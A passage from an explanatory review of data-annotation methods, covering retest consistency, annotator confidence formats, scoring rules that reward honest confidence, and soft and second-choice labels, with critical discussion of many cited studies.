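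Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. Participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. On one of the disputed pairs, they averaged 13.7 seconds for these answers and 9.1 seconds for their usual one. They also had to confirm every choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so misclicks caused few of the reversals.

The better explanation for these inconsistent choices is that they were close calls. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used the weights to score both patients. On disputed pairs, participants were less consistent when their scores for the two patients were closer (a correlation of 0.43 between the score gap and consistency). This analysis is slightly circular because the weights came from all of a participant's choices, including the repeated ones, so someone who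 kept switching on a pair would tend to get similar scores for its two patients. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from choices that participants made once. It found the same pattern among 404 people, who went against their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people reached their decisions. Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have grown tired and started taking shortcuts, or they may have worked out what mattered to them after making many choices. A designer would want to ignore tired answers and keep considered ones, but the choices look the same in both cases. Other participants kept using many features but changed the weight they gave them from session to session. Keswani and colleagues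 conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why a person changed their mind, and need to collect people's reasons as well.

Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict each participant's choices. In the method with the largest difference, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and weights both shifted than for people who were steady in both.

### Does a repeated answer show an opinion?

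Abercrombie and colleagues proposed combining the two kinds of agreement to diagnose why annotators disagree. They sort items, or whole datasets, into four groups. The percentages show the share of the 200 items in their experiment that fell into each group.

| | Low agreement between people | High agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| High self-agreement | Subjective: people hold different views (14.5%) | Straightforward (40.0%) |
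| Low self-agreement | Ambiguous or difficult, or poor annotation (36.5%) | Systematic errors, or a change in values (9.0%) |

The invented comment would count as subjective if all five annotators each repeated their original answer after two weeks, and as ambiguous if most of them changed theirs.

The case for calling the top-left group subjective is that people who are confused or careless won't keep giving the same answers. So if annotators repeat their answers and still disagree with each other, there must be a lasting difference between them, and that difference is one of opinion.

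Careless annotators can be very consistent. Someone who labels every comment "not offensive" without reading it has perfect self-agreement. Hidden items with obvious answers can catch this carelessness. Annotators who remember their earlier answers will also look consistent, even if they were confused the first time.

Once memory and carelessness have been ruled out, we can infer lasting differences between annotators from their repeated answers, but these aren't necessarily differences of opinion. Suppose Dev has misread the guidelines and believes that only swearing counts as offensive. He will label the comment about the slides "not offensive" every time, just as he would if he had understood the guidelines and found the joke harmless. Someone who doesn't know that a word is a slur will be equally consistent. In a project with one standard, these are errors, and repeating the task will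 never reveal them.

Low self-agreement is just as hard to interpret. The kidney studies suggest that people can waver because they see good reasons on both sides. Abercrombie and colleagues allow for this by including items with several valid answers in their ambiguous group, but that group also includes items that people labelled badly.

They expected few items in the bottom-right group, where people agree with each other but not with their own earlier answers. If each person's chance of choosing each label stays the same between rounds, average agreement between people can't exceed average self-agreement. An item can still land in this group by chance, because with only 16 annotators, a self-agreement rate of 75% on one item has a margin of error of about 21 points either way. Placements in the other groups are uncertain for the same reason.

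The Estonian dataset appears to be a real case of this rare pattern. Three annotators rated 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective), and two of them later rated 250 of the texts again. In the second round, their scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, but only at 0.579 and 0.419 with their own earlier scores.

The choice of texts probably explains much of this result. Gailit and colleagues picked 220 of the 250 because one annotator's first score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. This selects for scores that were unusual that day, which tend not to recur. Across all 1,000 texts, the same two annotators' first-round scores had a correlation of 0.627, so their agreement in the second round was close to normal for them. Abercrombie and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing items based on other people's labels.

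The order of the texts may also have affected the scores, even when annotators were careful and hadn't changed their opinion. One of the Estonian annotators thought that after several subjective texts in a row they had started looking for signs of objectivity, and so gave the next text a lower score.

To test their scheme, Abercrombie and colleagues had two postdoctoral researchers read the items that had caused disagreement and label each one subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. These expert labels had no significant relationship with the two kinds of agreement, and Abercrombie and colleagues report that they failed to validate the scheme. However, the experts also disagreed with each other about the causes, with a kappa of 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offensive language, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for reference. Labels that unreliable could not have confirmed even a correct scheme,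 so the test does not show whether the scheme is correct. It does suggest that reading an item is a poor way to tell why people disagree about it.

### A truth for each annotator

The statistical framework of Chew and colleagues makes it clearer what a retest can measure. In their model of annotator-specific truths, the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t depends on five things:

Yᵢⱼₜ ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

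The function f stands for the process that turns these influences into one of the available labels.

| Term | Meaning | Same on both occasions? |
|---|---|---|
| μⱼ | the reading of the item that people share | yes |
| δᵢⱼ | how this annotator's own reading differs from it | yes |
| βⱼ | how ambiguous or difficult the item is | yes |
| ρᵢ | the annotator's general habits, such as missing sarcasm | yes |
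| σᵢⱼₜ | passing influences, such as tiredness | no |

Only σ, which represents passing influences, changes between the two occasions, though it is more likely to affect the answer when an item is ambiguous. High self-agreement therefore shows that these influences had little effect. It doesn't distinguish δ, a real difference in interpretation, from ρ, which may be a persistent fault.

Chew and colleagues give an example of a label that is consistent but wrong by the annotator's own standard. Two annotators both believe that sarcasm can be offensive, but one regularly fails to notice it and labels "Whatever you say, boss" as not offensive both times it is shown. To detect such errors, researchers need to know which labels annotators would stand by after reflection.

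### Asking annotators to judge their own reasons

In the VariErr study, Weber-Genzel and colleagues had annotators explain their labels and later judge the explanations. The researchers counted a label as an error only if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own explanation for it.

One of their items pairs a statement that newspapers might charge only 5 or 6 cents for each preprint with the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the statement gives no maximum price, one chose entailment, and one chose contradiction. When they reviewed the explanations, all four rejected the one for entailment, including the annotator who had written it. The explanation for contradiction was that the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. The annotator who had written it now rejected it, but two of the other three accepted it.

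Contradiction is therefore an error by its author's verdict but a valid label by that of the other annotators. The researchers defined errors by the author's verdict, but they also calculated results for a stricter rule, under which at least two of the other three annotators must accept an explanation. The stricter rule would leave an average of 1.28 different labels per item, compared with 1.50 under the author's verdict. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 before the review to 0.50 under the author's verdict and 0.69 under the stricter rule. Some of that rise is inevitable, because removing labels that most annotators reject leaves the ones they agree on. The stricter rule also brings back majority voting, since it can discard an unusual reading that its author still considers right.

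This procedure can catch some errors that an ordinary retest would miss. An annotator who has misread a sentence sees how three other people read it and may notice the mistake. But the error remains if the annotator still misunderstands the task after reading the other explanations.

Chew and colleagues used these judgements to compare two definitions of error. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error when an error meant a departure from the consensus label, but about a third lower odds when it meant a label that the annotator later rejected. Annotators were apparently more willing to stand by their labels on the items where others disagreed with them, as one would expect if they had different but coherent readings. The ninefold figure is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used the pattern of labels to identify ambiguous items.

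To test directly for annotator-specific truths, they modelled the probability that judge k accepts the label that annotator i gave item j:

logit P(accept) = α + labellerᵢ + judgeₖ + itemⱼ + pairᵢₖ

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and α sets the overall rate of acceptance. The next three terms account for differences in how convincing each person's labels are, how lenient each judge is and how hard each item is. The pair term captures any remaining tendency of one person to accept another's reasoning. Chew and colleagues take this tendency as the sign of real differences in interpretation.

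The pair term is an indirect measure of those differences. In four of the 16 pairs, a person is judging their own labels, so a general habit of accepting one's own reasoning would increase the term. The researchers acknowledge that two annotators may accept each other's labels because they use the same shortcut, such as relying on how many words the two sentences share, or because they learned from the same examples. Experts may also side with experts and novices with novices, in which case the pattern would reflect differences in knowledge rather than the existence of more than one correct label.

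Explanations can also show that an annotator gave the same label twice for different reasons. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues asked people to judge whether a statement followed from a caption, and later whether it followed from the photograph that the caption described. Five people labelled and explained both versions of each item. The researchers compared all 850 pairs of explanations for 170 items where the pattern of disagreement changed between the versions. In 391 pairs, the annotator kept the same label and gave reasons clear enough to compare, and in 157 of these the reason had changed. Because the evidence had changed too, this does not measure how often reasons change when people label an identical item again.

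Some projects show people an existing annotation and ask them to correct it. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters revised earlier markings of errors in machine translations, some their own and some by other people or automatic systems. Separate groups of raters agreed more with each other after revising human markings, which suggests that many of the changes were corrections. However, the researchers had planted false errors, and raters left more of these unchanged than expected. Seeing an earlier answer can help people improve it, but it can also lead them to accept mistakes they would not have made themselves, so this kind of revision can't replace a retest in which people start from scratch.

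### Inconsistency as learning

Annotators may also change their answers because they have improved at the task. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, studied 25 people who looked for 20 social influence techniques, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues aimed at adolescents. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were adolescents, parents and teachers. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

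Annotators reported almost the same total number of techniques in both rounds (1,821 in the first and 1,816 in the second), but on average they kept only 65% of their first-round labels for a technique. They kept about three-quarters of the labels for flattery, which has clear signs in the text, but only 41% of those for "liking", a vaguer category. Self-agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.51 among the experts and 0.39 among the others.

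Many of the changes went in the same direction. In the second round, annotators used "liking" 25% less often and "labeling" 46% more often, and the most common change was from "liking" to "labeling". Random changes would have roughly cancelled out, so a shift shared by many people points to a change in how they understood the categories. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that annotators had learned to replace broad, intuitive categories with more specific ones.

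Several other results are consistent with learning. Annotators worked faster in the second round, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6. The experts listed an average of 3.3 possible consequences of giving in to the influence, up from 2.3, while the non-experts' average barely changed. In interviews, most participants said they had become quicker and more confident, though one found the later texts more ambiguous. But agreement between annotators rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, which could easily be chance.

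The researchers also tested whether the second-round labels were better for training models. They gave 30 labelled dialogues as examples to the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 and asked it to find techniques in the dialogues from the main phase. Its score was the number of techniques that both the model and the annotators found, divided by the number that either found. It scored 0.521 with first-round examples and 0.536 with second-round examples. A smaller model trained on the labels scored 0.007 higher with the second-round labels. These gains appeared when a technique counted as present if three of the five annotators had marked it. When two were enough, there was no clear difference.

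This result is weaker evidence of better labels than it seems, because the same 25 people also labelled the test dialogues, after the first round. The second-round examples may have matched the test labels more closely because the annotators had settled into the same habits, whether or not those habits were correct. The dataset has no independent set of correct answers to check the labels against.

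Besides practising between the rounds, annotators attended a session after labelling the first 30 dialogues. The researchers used it to answer questions and clear up technical misunderstandings. The study had no comparison group that attended the session and waited equally long without labelling anything, so it can't show how much of the change came from practice.

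## Asking annotators how confident they are

A retest takes weeks and shows only whether an annotator's answer changed. A project can also ask annotators how sure they are when they first choose a label. This may take only one extra click, but people use confidence scales differently and vary in how well they can tell when they are wrong.

### Five ways to ask

Suppose Ana leans slightly towards calling the comment about the slides offensive. Her answer would look different in each of the common formats.

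| Format | What Ana might enter | Answers per item |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | offensive, 2 | two |
| Percentage or slider | offensive, 55% | two |
| "Unsure" option | unsure | one |
| Likelihood for each label | offensive 55, not offensive 45 | one per plausible label |
| Yes, no or unsure for each label | offensive: yes; not offensive: unsure | one per label |

A confidence rating is quick to give, but its levels have no fixed meaning, so one person's 4 may be another's 3. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked three people which of two AI-generated images conveyed a more negative mood, and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average confidence ratings over the same 31 comparisons were 4.5, 4.3 and 3.5. Discarding every answer rated 3 or lower would probably remove far more of the third person's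 answers than the first person's, even if the third person judged better.

A percentage has a fixed meaning, and researchers can check its calibration where answers are right or wrong, but the numbers people give depend on much besides the item. In *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen, 2026), 104 volunteers outlined the objects in underwater photographs and rated their confidence in each outline on a slider from 0 to 100%. Some volunteers gave high ratings to everything in a clear picture, while others used the whole range even though their outlines were accurate. A colour chart appeared in four of the scenes, and average confidence in its outline was 78% in the simplest scene and 55% in the most cluttered one.

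In the same study, the group with the least idea of what to expect averaged about 55% confidence on the murkiest photographs, while the other groups averaged about 30%. The group's higher confidence was misplaced, since it outlined objects less accurately than the volunteers who had seen clearer pictures first. Those volunteers may have been less confident because they knew how much they could no longer see.

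A single percentage also doesn't show how an annotator's remaining doubt is divided when there are more than two labels. If an annotator is 60% sure that one sentence follows from another, the other 40% could belong to "neutral", to "contradiction" or to both.

An "unsure" option is the quickest format because it adds no question. But if it replaces the label, Ana's slight preference for "offensive" isn't recorded. Nor is the confidence level below which each person chooses "unsure", which might be 55% for Ana and 80% for someone else. And if "unsure" pays as well as an answer, some people may choose it to save effort.

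Asking for a likelihood for each label gives the most detail. For *dopanim*, Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024) showed 20 student assistants photographs of animals from 15 classes, many of which look alike, and gave them a slider for each class. Only the relative positions of the sliders mattered, and zero meant that the annotator had ruled that class out. A researcher can therefore distinguish an annotator torn between two similar animals from one who has no idea. However, annotators have to set a slider for every label they consider possible. In an earlier image dataset, CIFAR-10S, annotators gave probabilities only for the two most likely labels and marked the labels they could rule out.

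The students made more than 52,000 annotations, and about 67% were correct. They were right more often when they gave their top choice a higher likelihood, but they were overconfident at the top of the scale. Still, when Herde and colleagues weighted the votes by these likelihoods, a model trained on the results became more accurate in six of seven versions of the dataset. The gains were largest in the versions with the most false labels.

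Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, asked annotators to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every possible label. They avoided numerical ratings, citing psychological research showing that people are poor at putting numbers on their own uncertainty. They also rejected "select all that apply", because survey respondents tend to pick the first plausible option and think less about the others. A separate question for each label makes people consider all of them. They also cite survey research suggesting that an "unsure" option doesn't lead people to save effort by answering less carefully.

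This format has weaknesses too. Two "yes" answers don't show which label the annotator prefers, and people still differ in how much doubt they need before choosing "unsure". Annotators must also answer a question for every label, which is manageable for images of the digits 0 to 9, but a dataset with hundreds of labels would need a shortlist.

Pavlovic and colleagues' annotators took about 15 minutes to label some 70 images, or 12 to 13 seconds per image, and earned about £15.65 an hour. One person's answers on an image therefore cost roughly 5p, and six people's cost 33p, before any platform fees. None of these research groups timed two formats on the same items, so we can only guess how much more it costs to ask for more detail.

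### Relabelled digits

Pavlovic and colleagues designed their study to solve a problem in earlier research on soft labels. When researchers collect new labels from several people, they get a soft label for each item, but the new votes may also change the item's majority label. If a model trained on the soft labels performs better, the improvement could come from the soft labels or from the changed majority labels.

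The researchers relabelled about 3,000 images from MNIST and 2,500 from Ambiguous-MNIST, ranging from easy to hard. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, each labelled with the digit the writer meant to write. Ambiguous-MNIST contains synthetic images that blend two digits, with labels that come from the probabilities of a model trained on MNIST.

The researchers recruited 480 people from France, Germany and the United States, who each labelled about 70 images. Each image received about six annotations (range three to ten). Anyone who misread one of three clear digits hidden in the task was excluded. The researchers had wondered whether handwriting customs would matter, since people in different countries write 1 and 7 differently, but they found no notable regional differences.

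| | MNIST | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators gave the same label | 60% | 19% |
| Annotators unsure at least once, average per image | 14% | 42% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Majority label differs from the original | about 3% | about 33% |

The sample contained more hard images than a random one would, so the last row does not give error rates for the full datasets. A changed label also isn't always a correction. Someone may mean to write a 7 but produce a shape that most people read as a 1, in which case the original label records what the writer meant and the new one records what readers see. The synthetic images had no writer, so the 33% is how often people saw a different digit from the one given by the model's probabilities.

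To separate the two possible benefits, Pavlovic and colleagues trained versions of three small neural networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels, and tested every version against the new majority labels. The change from original to majority labels shows the effect of correction alone. The change from majority to soft labels keeps the top label the same, so any gain comes from the information about uncertainty. The table gives the change in accuracy at each step, in percentage points, as a range over the three networks.

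| Test images | Gain from corrected labels | Further gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| MNIST, contested | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Synthetic, unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Synthetic, contested | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Correcting the labels made little difference on MNIST, where the original labels were good. It made a large difference on synthetic images that annotators agreed about, since many of these had been mislabelled. On synthetic images that annotators disagreed about, soft labels helped at least as much as correction. So the earlier studies' gains could have come from either correction or soft labels, depending on how good the original labels were.

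The accuracy gains on MNIST rest on few images. The test set had 457 images, about 180 of them contested, so the strongest network's 2.9-point gain from soft labels amounts to about five images. The researchers averaged over six training runs, which reduces chance variation from training but not from the selection of test images.

Soft labels had a clearer effect on the networks' probabilities. Pavlovic and colleagues measured the distance between these probabilities and the annotators' distribution of labels, where zero is a perfect match. For the strongest network on contested MNIST images, the distance was 2.21 with the original labels, 1.66 with the new majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels. The distance barely changed on unanimous images. Some improvement was inevitable because the soft-label networks were trained on labels from the same pool of annotators they were then compared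 with.

Distinguishing "yes" from "unsure" made almost no difference to accuracy. In the main version of the soft labels, an "unsure" counted half as much as a "yes". When the researchers counted them equally, the strongest network's accuracy on contested images changed from 76.6% to 77.2% for MNIST and from 65.1% to 65.5% for the synthetic set. This suggests that the benefit came almost entirely from knowing which digits people considered possible, rather than how sure they were. The researchers did not test soft labels made from six ordinary votes, so it is unclear how much the answer format itself contributed.

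Pavlovic and colleagues show that a useful soft label needs fewer people than in an earlier image project, which collected about 50 labels per image. They warn that their results from small networks and simple digits may not hold for photographs, medical scans or text, where people disagree for other reasons.

### Paying for honest confidence

Annotators who earn a fixed amount per item have no financial reason to admit doubt. A bonus can make this worse if it pays more for correct answers given with higher confidence and deducts nothing for wrong ones, because annotators then earn the most by always claiming to be certain.

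A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which people expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. One such rule takes the stated probability p and pays 1 − (1 − p)² if the answer is right and 1 − p² if it is wrong. Someone who is 60% sure can expect to earn 0.76 by saying 60%, but only 0.60 by saying 100%.

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, devised a rule for tasks that let people skip questions. The project first chooses a threshold T, the lowest confidence at which it wants an answer. It then hides G check questions, whose answers it knows, among the others. With a maximum payment of M and a minimum of zero, the payment is

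M × Tᴳ × (the product of the scores on the check questions)

where a correct answer scores 1/T, a skipped question scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0.

Suppose the threshold is 80%, there are three check questions and the maximum is £2.50. The starting amount is £2.50 × 0.8³ = £1.28, and each correct answer multiplies it by 1.25. A worker who gets two check questions right has £2.00. If the third is whether a photograph shows the Golden Gate Bridge, the best choice depends on how sure the worker is.

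| Confidence in the answer | Expected payment for answering | Payment for skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 × £2.50 = £1.50 | £2.00 |
| 80% | 0.8 × £2.50 = £2.00 | £2.00 |
| 90% | 0.9 × £2.50 = £2.25 | £2.00 |

Workers don't know which questions are checks, so the same reasoning applies to every question. Shah and Zhou also extend the rule to several levels of confidence, such as "moderately sure" and "absolutely sure".

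They prove that no other rule both encourages honest skipping and pays the minimum to someone whose attempted check answers are all wrong. The rule also pays as little as possible to people who answer at random. Guessing on three yes-or-no checks would earn an average of 31p in this example. In experiments with more than 900 worker-task pairs on Amazon's crowdwork platform, error rates fell significantly, often by half or more, at the same or lower cost. Part of that fall comes from people skipping the questions they are most likely to get wrong, which the rule is meant to encourage.

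Under this rule, someone who skips every question still earns £1.28, about half the maximum. Using ten check questions instead of three would cut that to 27p. But one wrong answer loses the whole payment, and a worker who is right 95% of the time would get at least one of the ten wrong 40% of the time. The calculation also assumes people care only about average earnings. A worker who dislikes risk may take a sure £2.00 over a 90% chance of £2.50, and so skip questions the project wanted answered.

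Shah and Zhou restrict their method to questions with exactly one correct answer. A platform with a written policy could use it, because its experts can decide in advance which comments break the rules. A researcher who wants people's own views has no correct answer to check them against. If the researcher used the majority label instead, annotators would be paid for predicting the majority. Dev is 95% sure that the comment about the slides is harmless, but if he expects most people to find it offensive, he can expect to earn more by skipping it or voting against his own opinion.

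Another approach leaves payments unchanged and learns how each worker uses the confidence scale. *Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers' Self-Reported Confidence Scores* (Oyama, Baba and colleagues, 2013) starts from the observation that some workers are overconfident and others underconfident. As Baba explains in *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing*, the model for yes-or-no questions estimates how often each worker answers correctly and how often they report high confidence for each combination of true answer and given answer. The model isn't given the true answers, so it alternates between estimating them from the workers' labels and confidence, and re-estimating these rates from the inferred answers.

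In a simplified example, two workers are each right 70% of the time. The first reports high confidence on 95% of their right answers and 90% of their wrong ones. The second reports high confidence on 80% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones. When the first worker reports high confidence, the chance that the answer is right rises only from 70% to 71%. When the second worker does, it rises to 90%. When the second worker reports low confidence, it falls to 37%, so the opposite answer is more likely to be right.

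Oyama and colleagues found that adding confidence in this way could make combined labels more accurate in image labelling and question answering. Baba acknowledges that methods of this kind assume that reliable workers agree on a correct answer, and do not suit questions with several correct answers. The model would treat a confident minority as overconfident if it were applied to opinions about insults.

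### Does low confidence mean an ambiguous item?

Researchers often want to use low confidence as a sign that an item is ambiguous. This requires annotators to use the confidence scale the same way and to know when they may be wrong. Averaging helps with the first requirement if the same people rate every item, because a habitually cautious person lowers all the averages equally. It helps less with the second, because if five annotators all miss the sarcasm in a comment, they may all be certain, and the average will be high.

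Confidence ratings are hardest to interpret when annotators are sure of opposite labels for an insult. Suppose Chloe is 90% sure that a comment is offensive, and Dev is 95% sure that it is not. If the question asks for their own views, both may be reporting them correctly. Their average confidence is 92.5%, and it would be the same if they had agreed on the label. Here confidence measures how clear the comment seems to each annotator, and their disagreement shows that it is ambiguous.

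Two studies found that annotators agreed more when they were more confident. In *Emotion Ratings*, Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021) had people judge whether each of 700 sentences expressed emotion or was neutral, and rate their confidence. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) gave annotators 150 pairs of conversations between a customer and an AI agent. The annotators chose which conversation was friendlier, clearer or better at solving the problem, and marked their choice as a guess, a leaning or certain. The studies of underwater photographs and AI-generated images gave less encouraging results.

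| Study | Confidence compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Troiano and colleagues | agreement | lower confidence indicates more disagreement |
| Chang and colleagues | agreement | alpha of 0.545 where all three annotators were certain, 0.270 elsewhere |
| Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | accuracy | no confidence threshold for individuals beat keeping every outline |
| Tian and colleagues | agreement | slightly higher confidence on unanimous pairs, not significant |

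Troiano and colleagues also found that people were more confident about sentences with stronger emotion. This fits the idea that confidence measures ambiguity, because a faintly emotional sentence is hard to tell from a neutral one. But a low confidence rating may then reflect weak emotion rather than doubt about how to read the sentence. Troiano and colleagues also point out that, conversely, a model trained to predict how intense an emotion is may be learning how confident the annotators were.

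Chang et al. had six of their colleagues annotate pairs of conversations, in two panels of three with 75 pairs per panel. All three annotators on a panel were certain about only 41 of the 150 pairs. The published interval for alpha over all 150 pairs is about 0.1 either side, so the margin for 41 pairs must be around 0.2. The size of the gap between 0.545 and 0.270 is therefore very uncertain.

Within each panel, agreement was about 16 percentage points higher when both annotators were certain, so the gap does not arise merely because one panel was both more confident and more consistent. Pairs of annotators in the first panel agreed 81% of the time when both were certain and 65% of the time otherwise. In the second panel, pairs agreed 73% and 57% of the time, respectively.

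In the same data, both annotators were certain in 176 comparisons across the two panels, and they chose different conversations in 39 of these (22%). If each comparison had one right answer and annotators made independent mistakes, this rate would mean that "certain" annotators were right only about 87% of the time. Otherwise, some of them were applying different standards of friendliness or clarity. The labels alone don't show which explanation is correct. None of these comparisons concerned insults, but they show that two annotators who are both certain can often disagree, even about customer service.

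Despite the underwater result, an annotator's confidence may carry some information about accuracy. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues had reliable outlines from pictures of the same scenes in clear water. They discarded the volunteers' outlines below each level of confidence in turn and measured how well the remaining ones covered the true objects. Discarding an outline helps on this measure only if what it gets wrong outweighs what it gets right. Many hesitant outlines were correct, so removing them lost real objects.

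In clear and moderately murky water, the outlines volunteers were more confident about tended to fit the objects better, though the correlation was weak (0.26). In the murkiest water, where mistakes were most common, the correlation disappeared (−0.01). Average confidence fell as the water became murkier, so the volunteers could tell that a picture was hard, but in the hardest pictures they couldn't tell which of their outlines were wrong.

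Agreement between volunteers was a much better guide. When the researchers kept only the areas that enough people had marked, the result matched or beat the best individual's outlines. But agreement failed too when nearly everyone overlooked an object, which happened more often in murky water.

Tian and colleagues concluded that confidence is of little use for weighting answers if it doesn't follow agreement, but they had too little data to show that it doesn't. As expected, average confidence was higher on unanimous pairs (4.24) than on split ones (4.00), and higher when a person voted with the majority (4.18) than when they did not (3.86). Only 14 votes were dissenting, so the margin of error on the second difference is roughly 0.6 points either way. The true difference could be zero or almost a full point.

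For the relabelled digits, Pavlovic and colleagues compared the share of annotators who were unsure about each image with how confident the networks were in its label. Even networks trained only on majority labels, which carry no information about annotators' doubts, were less confident about images that made people unsure (correlations of −0.34 to −0.47). The same shapes seem to have been difficult for both people and networks. This supports treating doubt as a property of the item when the difficulty is visual, as with a badly written 4. It provides little evidence about comments that everyone can read but whose offensiveness depends on the reader.

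Confidence ratings are therefore more useful alongside labels than in place of them. Tian and colleagues suggest that when annotators agree but are unsure, the difference between the options may be real but slight, and that when they disagree but are all confident, they may be interpreting the item in fundamentally different ways. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed a similar diagnosis, using a second round of labelling instead of confidence. Relying on confidence has a similar weakness to their method, because an annotator who has misread the guidelines can be as certain as one who understood them.

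The wording of the question can remove some of this confusion. "How sure are you that this comment offends you?" is about Dev's own reaction, which he knows well. "How sure are you that it breaks the policy?" is about a rule he may have misunderstood, and check questions with known answers can reveal whether he has. An answer of 95% means something different in each case, so a dataset's users need to know which question the annotators answered.

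## Second-choice labels and soft labels

A second choice shows which other label an annotator considers most likely, which a confidence rating does not. Suppose an annotator is 60% sure of entailment for a pair of sentences that would split people 60/35/5 between entailment, neutral and contradiction. With the rating alone, a researcher has to divide the other 40% evenly, which gives 60/20/20 and puts 15 points on contradiction that belong to neutral. If the annotator also names neutral as a second choice, and the researcher assigns it the whole remainder, the soft label is 60/40/0 and misplaces only 5 points.

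Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, prove that confidence and second choices correct separate errors. They write a soft label as a mixture:

soft label = λ × (everything on the chosen label) + (1 − λ) × (a distribution over the other labels)

They measure its distance from the true distribution by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. The distance splits into two parts. One depends only on how close λ is to p, the true probability of the chosen label. The other is

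(1 − p) × (divergence between the true and the assumed division of the remainder)

A better confidence rating reduces only the error in λ, and a better second choice reduces only the error in how the remainder is divided among the other labels. With two labels, the whole remainder goes to the label the annotator didn't choose first. Ana's second choice for the comment about the slides shows that she could accept "not offensive", but it adds nothing to a soft label that already includes her 55% confidence rating.

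Sugiyama and Uchida also ran simulations on eight datasets. For each dataset, they trained a network and treated its probabilities as the true distribution. They drew one label per item from it, gave that label 90%, and gave the other 10% to the most likely remaining label or split it between the top two. At every training set size, classifiers trained on these labels were more accurate than those trained on the drawn labels alone. But the simulated second choices came straight from the true distribution, and people's second choices are much less accurate.

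### What people's second choices cost and add

In *DualLabel*, Chang, He and colleagues (2022) had 24 crowdworkers identify dog breeds in photographs. The workers were not experts, though 18 had owned dogs. The photographs showed the 12 breeds that had been hardest for an earlier classifier and the 12 that had been easiest. Each worker labelled 60 photographs with a single label and 60 with a first choice and an optional second.

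Average times were similar, at 10 minutes 6 seconds for single labels and 10 minutes 37 seconds with second choices. On the hard breeds, workers took 12 minutes 25 seconds with single labels and 9 minutes 36 seconds with second choices. Chang, He and colleagues conclude that a second choice saves time when images are difficult, but the design does not support this. The 12 people who gave single labels to the hard breeds also gave second choices to the easy breeds, and they were slower than the other 12 on both sets. Second choices may have looked faster on the hard breeds only because faster people gave them.

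The workers gave second choices for 957 of 1,440 photographs, almost equally often for the hard and easy breeds. The breeds that were easy for a classifier may not have been easy for people, since they included three sizes of poodle. First choices were right 71% of the time and second choices 12%, but a second choice can be right only when the first is wrong. Second choices were right for between 28% and 42% of the photographs where the first choice was wrong, depending on whether the 12% refers to all photographs or only to those with a second choice. Random guessing would have been right for 9% of them.

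The researchers then trained image classifiers on the labels, giving the first choice twice the weight of the second. Accuracy rose from about 72% to 82% on the hard breeds and from about 78% to 84% on the easy ones, though the gain on the easy breeds was not significant. On the hard breeds, first choices were as accurate as single labels, so better first choices don't explain the gain. However, the researchers trained each classifier only once and did not test whether other ways of softening the labels would have worked as well.

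*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) produced CIFAR-10S, an image dataset in which annotators gave probabilities for up to two labels and listed the labels they ruled out. Their first choice matched the image's original label 84% of the time, and either their first or second choice matched it 92% of the time.

Models trained on detailed answers from about six annotators per image performed about as well as models trained on CIFAR-10H, an earlier dataset with about 51 ordinary votes per image. But a detailed answer took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for an ordinary vote, so the method needed far fewer annotators but about twice as much of their time in total (192 seconds per image, compared with about 92). It therefore suits projects where qualified annotators are scarce, such as medical ones, better than projects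 that can hire a crowd.

Collins and colleagues also trained models on parts of each answer. The loss in the table below is lower when a model's probabilities are closer to people's labels. The researchers estimated the times by assuming that each of the five inputs took equally long.

| What the soft label uses | Estimated time, six people | Loss on CIFAR-10H labels | Loss on the new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
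| First choice with its probability | 77 s | 1.320 | 2.512 |
| Both choices, no probabilities | 77 s | 1.300 | 2.448 |
| Both choices with probabilities | 154 s | 1.287 | 2.437 |
| Both, plus labels ruled out | 192 s | 1.281 | 2.355 |

For the same estimated effort, naming a second choice did slightly better than giving a probability for the first choice. The margins of error are larger than most of these gaps, so the table shows only that a second choice alone is unlikely to be much worse than a probability. The annotators were also told to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might respond, so their answers may partly be predictions of other people's votes.

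### Combining ratings, second choices and agreement

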